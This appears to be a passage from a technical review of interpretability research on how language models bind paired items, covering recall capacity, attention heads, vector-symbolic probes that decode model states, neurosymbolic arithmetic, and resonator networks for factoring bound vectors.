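| What the copied vector specifies | Answer in the receiving prompt |
|---|---|
| Position: the second pair | jam |
| The name in the question: whatever goes with Ann | ale |
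| A pointer to the answer: the word "pie" | pie |
| Nothing relevant | tea |

All three mechanisms affected the answer. Position largely determined it when it pointed to the start or end of the list. In the middle of a 20-group list, position accounted for only about 20 percent of Gemma-2-2b's answers, and many of the remaining errors fell on nearby groups. For groups in the middle, the model relied more on the name in the question or on the pointer, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the lexical and reflexive mechanisms.

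The model needs a pointer because a token's vector can't contain information about later words. If "Tim" comes before "tea", the vector for "Tim" can't be marked with "tea", so the model can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name with that mark. The vector for "tea" can instead hold a pointer back to "Tim". To check that the copied vector held a pointer rather than the answer itself, the researchers used source prompts whose answer did not appear in the receiving prompt. Copying the vector before the lookup did not produce that answer, but copying it one layer later did.

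Gur-Arieh and colleagues then fitted a formula that adds a sharp peak for the name, a sharp peak for the pointer and a wider bump for position. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, its predictions of Gemma-2-2b's output scored about 0.95. A formula that used only position, and treated it as exact, scored 0.44, slightly worse than guessing evenly among the groups. The fit used averages over 150 prompts for each setting, so it predicts the typical pattern of answers rather than individual answers.

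The bump for position resembles unbinding with overlapping roles, where asking for the tenth pair also returns some of the ninth and eleventh. Feng and Steinhardt saw something similar when they constructed new tags. The model could use the tags only if they were far enough apart from each other. Linear probes also distinguished middle positions less accurately as the list got longer. If this reading is right, the crosstalk comes from similar roles rather than from too many items in one vector.

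### How many pairs small models recall

*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measured how recall declines as a prompt lists more pairs of names and tasks. Each prompt gave a one-word task for each name, then asked for one person's task. The paper defined capacity as the number of pairs at which recall falls to halfway between its single-pair level and chance. Among 11 models with up to 3 billion parameters, capacity grew roughly as the 0.82 power of the parameter count.

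In a coarser survey of larger models, capacity followed size less regularly. The Pythia models' capacity stayed between 3 and 6 pairs from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In the Qwen2.5 family, capacity rose from 3 to 10 to at least 24, then fell to 16, as size increased from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Models with training recipes from before 2023 had a median capacity of 3 pairs, compared with 16 for newer ones. A Pythia model with 12 billion parameters surely has room for four short pairs on separate tokens, so its failures probably come from how it stores or looks up the pairs.

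If crosstalk between names caused the errors, names with similar vectors should produce more of them. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested this on seven models and found that, after accounting for a pair's place in the list, the similarity of the name vectors added almost nothing to their predictions of errors. The wrong answers also did not tend to belong to the most similar name. They didn't tend to come from neighbouring pairs either, as would be expected if the models represented position imprecisely, though these prompts had 256 tokens of filler before the question.

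They also show that a recall curve can't identify where recall fails. Any curve could come from a model that loses some pairs and reads the rest perfectly, or from one that keeps every pair but sometimes fails to find it. Only interventions on the model's vectors could distinguish the two.

### Which heads do the work

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that attention patterns can mislead researchers looking for soft unbinding. A head that reads Bob's city should attend to it, and the researchers chose heads in OLMoE, which activates about one billion parameters per token, by how much they attended to the correct city. Disabling the top five, excluding heads that mainly attended to the start of the text, lowered accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, while disabling a circuit of heads that attend to the previous token lowered it by 37.6 points.

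That result makes sense if the circuit builds the pair of person and city. A head that copies information from each token to the next could mark a city with the person just mentioned, and other heads could then find that city. If so, the heads that build a pair may not attend to it when the model answers the question.

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied texts in which an object's attribute changes. They identified a small set of heads that passes on the updated binding and uses it when a question asks about the object. The binding information appeared in the heads' queries and keys in Gemma models, and mainly in the keys in Llama models. Both results fit the proposal that keys carry roles, although the role here is an arbitrary link between two words rather than a grammatical category such as subject.

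### Two pairs on one token

A transformer can avoid binding in the VSA sense by using separate tokens, so a sentence that puts two pairs on one token is a harder test. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) used sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The model had to complete a statement such as "Alice is the one who prepares".

The two objects come after the same four words, so a plain sum would be the same for both:

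food: Alice + prepares + Bob + consumes

drinks: Bob + prepares + Alice + consumes

Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance, and larger models such as Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-R1 often got the answer wrong. Most did almost perfectly when each pair had its own sentence. A model could score 75 percent by storing one pair for each object and guessing the other, so even that score would not show that it had kept both pairs. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025, usually succeeded. Bogdan and Lindsey don't know how these two models did it. The models may bind each person to a verb in one vector, or spread the two pairs over neighbouring tokens, such as "food" and the full stop.

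The models had to answer immediately. A model allowed to write out its reasoning can first rewrite the sentence as "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food", which puts the pairs back on separate tokens.

Bogdan and Lindsey also found that one vector can contain facts about two people without the model using them equally. In descriptions of eight characters, Qwen3-32B's vectors encoded the current character's trait in one set of directions and the previous character's in another. They call these sets slots. If the model marked "previous" by rotating the vectors for all traits in the same way, the similarities between traits would be the same in both slots, but they correlated at only 0.34. This counts against rotation, one simple kind of matrix binding. It doesn't rule out a matrix that stretches some directions, which could change the similarities. The comparison also used probe weights rather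 than the model's own vectors.

The model used the previous-character slot for questions such as "Who came after Alice?" But when asked for the name of the tall character, it relied only on the tokens that described that character. The next character's tokens held a copy of this information that a linear probe could read, but replacing the copy had no effect on the answer. This kind of copying would make a role-filler formula fit well even where the model's answers depend on something else.

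### A transformer built to process symbols

Despite these failures, transformers can be built to process symbols exactly. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky and Fernandez (2024) designed PSL, a programming language based on production systems, a classic form of symbolic AI in which a program consists of rules that act whenever their conditions hold. Their compiler turns a PSL program into the weights of a transformer that carries out the program exactly. They also showed that PSL is Turing universal, so it can express any computation.

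In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, and it often requires a model to apply a pattern to words it has never seen in that pattern. The construction shows that a network of attention layers can do this by manipulating symbols, which critics of neural networks had long doubted. Because the designers chose every weight, they know what each part does. But the compiler produces a particular type of transformer, which Smolensky and Fernandez present as a source of ideas for improving existing ones. The construction is not evidence that training would find the same weights.

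A compiled program that performs an exact lookup would retrieve the third pair in a list as reliably as the tenth, regardless of filler text. In the trained models tested, however, retrieval depended on the pair's position, the amount of filler and the training recipe. These models seem to combine several approximate methods that usually give the same answer. Training the compiled architecture from random weights on the same tasks would show whether the difference comes from the architecture or from the solution that training produces.

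## Decoding a language model's state with a codebook

A role-filler formula predicts a network's state from a known input. Decoding an unfamiliar state means working in reverse, from the state to its symbols. *Hyperdimensional Probe* (Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues, 2025) did this by training a small network, the encoder, to translate a language model's vectors into a VSA. Because the researchers chose the codebook, they could then recover words by unbinding and clean-up.

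### From "Mexico" to "peso"

Bronzini and colleagues used 114,099 analogies such as "Denmark : krone = Mexico : peso", which cover currencies, capitals, family relations, grammatical forms and simple arithmetic. Their codebook gives each of 2,996 words a random vector of 4,096 components, all +1 or −1. Binding is the elementwise product, and the encoder's training target for this example is

y = sign(Denmark ⊙ krone + Mexico ⊙ peso),

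where "sign" rounds every component to +1 or −1.

The language model never receives the last word, so the encoder has to produce a vector containing "peso" from the model's state just before the answer:

1. Run the model on "Denmark : krone = Mexico :" and record its vectors at the final colon, from the middle layer to the last. For OLMo-2, this gives 33 vectors of 5,120 components.
2. Sort these vectors into five clusters, average each cluster and add the averages, which leaves one vector of 5,120 components.
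3. Feed this vector to the encoder, a three-layer network with 55 to 71 million parameters, which outputs 4,096 numbers.
4. Multiply the output by the codebook vector for Mexico.
5. Compare the result with the codebook, ignoring any word whose cosine similarity is 0.1 or less. The best match should be "peso".

Two random pairs disagree in half their components, and their sum is zero there, so the target depends on how ties are rounded. The reported scores imply that ties become −1. When the encoder received scrambled states, its output was nearly constant and negative, yet 75 percent of its signs were right, as expected if three-quarters of the target's components were −1. With this rounding, a perfect encoder's output, once unbound with Mexico, has a cosine of about 0.5 with "peso". The cosine with unrelated words has a standard deviation of 0.016, so crosstalk is negligible. The trained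 encoders got 92 to 94 percent of signs right.

The fourth step requires choosing a word to unbind with. Bronzini and colleagues tried the prompt's words and combinations of them, compared each result with the prompt's words and the expected answer, and picked the best. Because the comparison uses the expected answer, someone who didn't know it couldn't choose in quite the same way. The chosen word was the right one, such as Mexico, in 80 percent of cases.

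### Scores on six models

The prompts in the main test had a new wording, "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to". The table shows the percentage of cases in which each method found the expected word. The logit lens applies the model's own output matrix to its intermediate layers to get next-word predictions from them.

| Model | Model's own answer | Logit lens | Autoencoder, top 10 features | Autoencoder, top 100 features | Hyperdimensional Probe |
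|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-medium | 26.7 | 30.0 | 6.3 | 40.2 | 69.2 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 36.9 | 41.3 | 20.5 | 86.3 | 77.8 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 35.2 | 46.7 | 59.5 | 92.6 | 89.1 |
| Phi-4 | 51.9 | 58.5 | 74.9 | 91.8 | 88.7 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 52.9 | 71.4 | 52.6 | 89.3 | 87.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.1 | 77.3 | 60.4 | 92.3 | 86.6 |
| Average | 35.2 | 54.2 | 45.7 | 82.1 | 83.2 |

Only the probe was trained on the correct answers, which gave it an advantage over the other methods. The logit lens needs no training, and the autoencoders were trained without labels. It would be more informative to compare the probe with an ordinary one trained on the same analogies to name the missing word. Bronzini and colleagues did not include this comparison, arguing that probes not based on VSAs would require a fundamentally different approach. The scores therefore don't show that the vector-symbolic format helps.

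Llama 4 Scout usually produced a space instead of a word, which explains much of its low score. Even when the expected word was not among the model's five most likely outputs, the probe still recovered the word and its partner 70 percent of the time. Bronzini and colleagues take the probe's success on this model as a sign that the model's state contains the answer, but the encoder may have supplied it instead.

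In a second experiment, the encoder produced a sum of the concepts in a reading-comprehension question, with no binding. As Llama 3.1 wrote its answers, the concepts found in its state became less similar to those in the question, by 4.8 percent overall and 8.0 percent when the answer was wrong. Bronzini and colleagues suggest that the model's mistakes come from losing focus on the question. However, the correlation between answer quality and the share of question concepts still present in the state was only 0.2.

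### What the encoder could add

The test prompts used the same word pairs as the training prompts, with new wording. During training, the encoder received many states from prompts about Mexico and currencies, always with a target containing Mexico ⊙ peso. The encoder could have learned to recognise the topic and output the stored product, even if the language model's state did not encode "peso".

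Bronzini and colleagues ran two controls. The probe found the expected word 8.0 percent of the time with scrambled states and 9.9 percent of the time with unbinding words unrelated to the input. The encoder's output therefore depends on the state, but the controls can't show whether the state contains the answer or only the question.

The failures are ambiguous for the same reason. In Llama 4 and OLMo-2, the probe found no concepts for 89.5 percent of arithmetic analogies and 34.8 percent of those about categories, such as "limousine is to car as monorail is to", compared with 7 percent or less for every other type. Bronzini and colleagues suggest that these two types require more abstract reasoning. But they also have the fewest examples in the corpus, so the encoder had less chance to learn them.

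Even if the state contains "peso", it might not contain a bound pair. The encoder is nonlinear, so it could read the two words from separate parts of the state and multiply their codebook vectors itself. The researchers drew those vectors at random, and the language model had no access to them.

Several further controls could separate these explanations:

- **Random partners.** Train a second encoder on targets in which each key has a fixed but random partner, such as Mexico with "daughter". If it does equally well on the usual test, the encoder can memorise pairs, and the original score says little about the state.
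- **Pairs made up in the prompt.** State arbitrary pairings in the prompt, and test on pairs that never occurred together in training. Success would show that the state contains the pairing, because the encoder could not have memorised it.
- **A linear encoder.** Repeat the previous test with an encoder that is a single matrix, and leave the target sum unrounded. If the state only adds a contribution from each word, no matrix can turn it into the correct product for every combination. Success on new pairs would therefore be evidence of multiplicative binding in the state itself.
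- **Edits.** Replace "peso" with another word in the decoded vector, translate the result back into a model state, and check whether the model's answer changes to match.

The published encoder works in only one direction, so it can't be used for edits. Bronzini and colleagues report early results from a two-way version that changes the language a model writes in, with success rates from 20 to 96 percent depending on the language pair. Those edits replace a single concept, such as "German", so they don't test binding.

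### Running a program on the decoded state

Dhanraj (2025), in *Integrating Symbolic Reasoning into Large Language Models*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, did send the result back to the model. The method first appeared in *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs using Neurosymbolic Representations* (2025), a paper with Chris Eliasmith. It uses holographic reduced representations, which bind by circular convolution (⊛). The target for "What is 842 mod 910?" is

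first ⊛ (hundreds ⊛ 8 + tens ⊛ 4 + ones ⊛ 2) + second ⊛ (hundreds ⊛ 9 + tens ⊛ 1 + ones ⊛ 0) + type ⊛ modulo.

A trained matrix converts the last token's vector at layer 17 of Llama 3.1 8B into this form, with 2,048 components. Unbinding gives the six digits and the type of problem, and an ordinary Python function calculates the answer. The system encodes the answer as a vector, and a second matrix converts that into a vector the model can use. The system averages this with the model's original vector, and the model continues from the result. If the decoded problem type isn't similar enough to one the system has a program for, the system does nothing.

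The table gives accuracy in percent on some of the tasks. Fine-tuning here means training a small set of added weights (LoRA).

| Task | With the program | Unaided | Step-by-step reasoning | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modulo | 98.7 | 53.5 | 69.7 | 51.5 |
| Multiplication, last three digits | 95.6 | 1.1 | 25.3 | 4.5 |
| Greatest common divisor | 94.2 | 62.6 | 93.2 | 74.5 |
| Square, then modulo | 58.9 | 7.0 | 32.7 | 5.5 |
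| Bitwise XOR | 99.4 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| Average of all eight trained tasks | 90.4 | 17.6 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| Addition, which has no program | 98.2 | 100.0 | 78.8 | 46.5 |

Dhanraj reports that the system solved 15.4 times more problems than step-by-step reasoning and fine-tuning. That figure averages the ratios for individual tasks, so tasks where the other methods almost always fail raise it the most. On XOR, for example, the system solved 90 times as many problems as step-by-step reasoning. Its average accuracy across tasks was about three times that of step-by-step reasoning. The system also used Python for the arithmetic, so it would be fairer to compare it with a model that can call a calculator.

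The encoder read the problems accurately, with error rates between 0.5 and 1.2 percent for each digit place. It can't have memorised whole problems, since two three-digit numbers form a million possible pairs and there were only 20,000 training examples. Dhanraj argues that a matrix could not extract the numbers and the problem type unless the model's state already represented them separately.

That argument supports linear accessibility but not binding. The roles in the target are fixed, so the target is a linear function of the digit in each place and the type of problem. A matrix that produces the target is therefore equivalent to seven ordinary linear probes followed by a fixed matrix that does all the binding. The encoder would work just as well on a state that used an unrelated vector for each combination of digit and place.

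A later version replaced the matrix with an encoder, a small transformer that reads the vectors of all the tokens in the question. With only 1,000 examples and varied wording, the encoder raised average accuracy from 53.6 to 93.1 percent. It worked best at layer 2, where Llama has barely begun to process the question. The encoder may therefore be doing much of the work of assembling the problem, so its success is weaker evidence about Llama's own representations.

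Dhanraj also tried three other applications and calls the results preliminary. In one, Llama used vectors built from another model's labels for an image to answer whether the image contained a given object. It was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The other two stored a small grid world and the model's earlier guesses at a number puzzle.

### Searching when both factors are unknown

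Unbinding Mexico ⊙ peso requires knowing one of the two words. If neither is known, comparing the pair with the codebook doesn't help, because a bound pair is nearly perpendicular to both its members. A guess with one correct word also looks no better than a guess with none, so a simple search has to test whole combinations. *Integer Factorization with Compositional Distributed Representations* (2022) points out that two factors with 100 options each give 10,000 combinations. In general, F factors with K options each give K^F combinations. The Hyperdimensional Probe's 2,996 words form about 4.5 million possible pairs.

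*Resonator networks for factoring distributed representations of data structures* (2020) introduced a way to search without listing the combinations. Suppose s = x ⊙ y ⊙ z, and each factor comes from its own codebook of K bipolar vectors. A resonator network works as follows:

1. For each factor, start with a guess that combines every option, by adding all the vectors in its codebook and rounding to +1 or −1.
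2. To improve the guess for x, multiply s by the current guesses for y and z. If both were right, the result would be exactly x.
3. Compute the similarity between the result and every vector in the codebook for x.
4. Add up those codebook vectors, each weighted by its similarity, and round again. This is the new guess for x.
5. Do the same for y and z, and repeat until the guesses stop changing.

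Because each guess is a mixture of codebook vectors, one multiplication tests many combinations at once. With three codebooks of 100 vectors, each round takes 300 comparisons, while checking every combination would take a million.

However, the mixtures add crosstalk. When K is 100, the initial guess for a factor has a cosine of only about 0.08 with the right vector. With two factors and 1,000 components, the correct option in step 3 scores 0.08, which is 2.5 standard deviations above the average wrong option. With three factors, the two weak guesses multiply and the score drops to 0.0064, or a fifth of a standard deviation, so the search starts almost at random. *Cellular Automata Can Reduce Memory Requirements of Collective-State Computing* (2020) describes the guesses as fluctuating at first, dominated by crosstalk. Once one guess moves towards the right vector, unbinding with it gives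 less noisy estimates of the other factors, which in turn improve it.

A resonator's search can fail. *Resonator Networks outperform optimization methods at solving high-dimensional vector factorization* (2019) found that resonators could handle far larger problems than the alternatives it tested, but that noise in one factor's guess spreads to the others. *Robot Arm Control via Cognitive Map Learners* (2026) restarts the search after 50 unsuccessful rounds, replacing some of the guesses with random vectors. *Hypervectors from Optical Disorder* allowed six attempts of up to 80 rounds each and defined a resonator's capacity as the number of combinations at which half of the searches succeed.

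### Several unknown pairs in one vector

If a state is the sum of several unknown pairs, a resonator can find one pair, subtract it and search again. *Decoding Superpositions of Bound Symbols Represented by Distributed Representations* (Hersche, Opala and colleagues) explains why this often fails. If the state contains four pairs, subtracting a correct answer leaves three, but subtracting a wrong one leaves all four and adds a fifth vector as noise. That noise makes the next search more likely to fail, and each further failure adds more.

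Their remedy combines sequential and parallel decoding. At each step, the decoder makes several randomly rounded copies of the state, in which each component becomes +1 or −1 with a probability that depends on its value. Because the rounding is random, different copies favour different pairs. A resonator factors each copy, and the decoder keeps the candidate most similar to the original state. It then subtracts that candidate in proportion to the similarity, so a doubtful answer distorts the state less. At the end, it returns the distinct answers that best match the original state.

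Hersche and colleagues tested this on vectors of 256 components, with two codebooks of 110 symbols and therefore 12,100 possible pairs. They counted how many pairs each decoder could recover with more than 99 percent accuracy:

| Decoder | Pairs recovered |
|---|---|
| One search per pair, subtracting each answer | 1 |
| Two or four times as many searches, one after another | 5 |
| Four parallel searches at each step | 8 |

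The combined decoder recovers eight pairs, eight times as many as the basic method, but a sequential decoder that makes the same number of searches already recovers five. According to the capacity theory for random codes, comparing the state with all 12,100 pairs without subtracting anything would recover about six. The combined decoder therefore exceeds the limit of this simple readout without listing every pair.

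They also trained an image-recognition network to output a sum of bound vectors, each recording the position, type, size and colour of one object in a visual puzzle. For grids with up to nine objects, the resonator-based decoder was 99.3 percent accurate when it was given the number of objects, compared with 95.3 percent for checking all 6,600 combinations. Without that number, both methods were 83.6 percent accurate. As with the Hyperdimensional Probe, the output has vector-symbolic form because the researchers trained the network to produce it.

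Applying a resonator directly to a language model's state would be harder. The method needs the model's codebook and binding rule, which a researcher would first have to estimate, for example by fitting a role-filler formula. The fitted vectors would also be harder to work with than random ones, because related words tend to have similar vectors. *Coupled Inference in Diffusion Models for Semantic Decomposition* (2026) describes a resonator as a set of linked Hopfield networks, memories that settle into stored patterns. If the stored vectors are highly correlated, such a network may settle on a vector that isn't in the codebook. If the fitted formula has only a few roles, though, a researcher can unbind each one in turn without a resonator.
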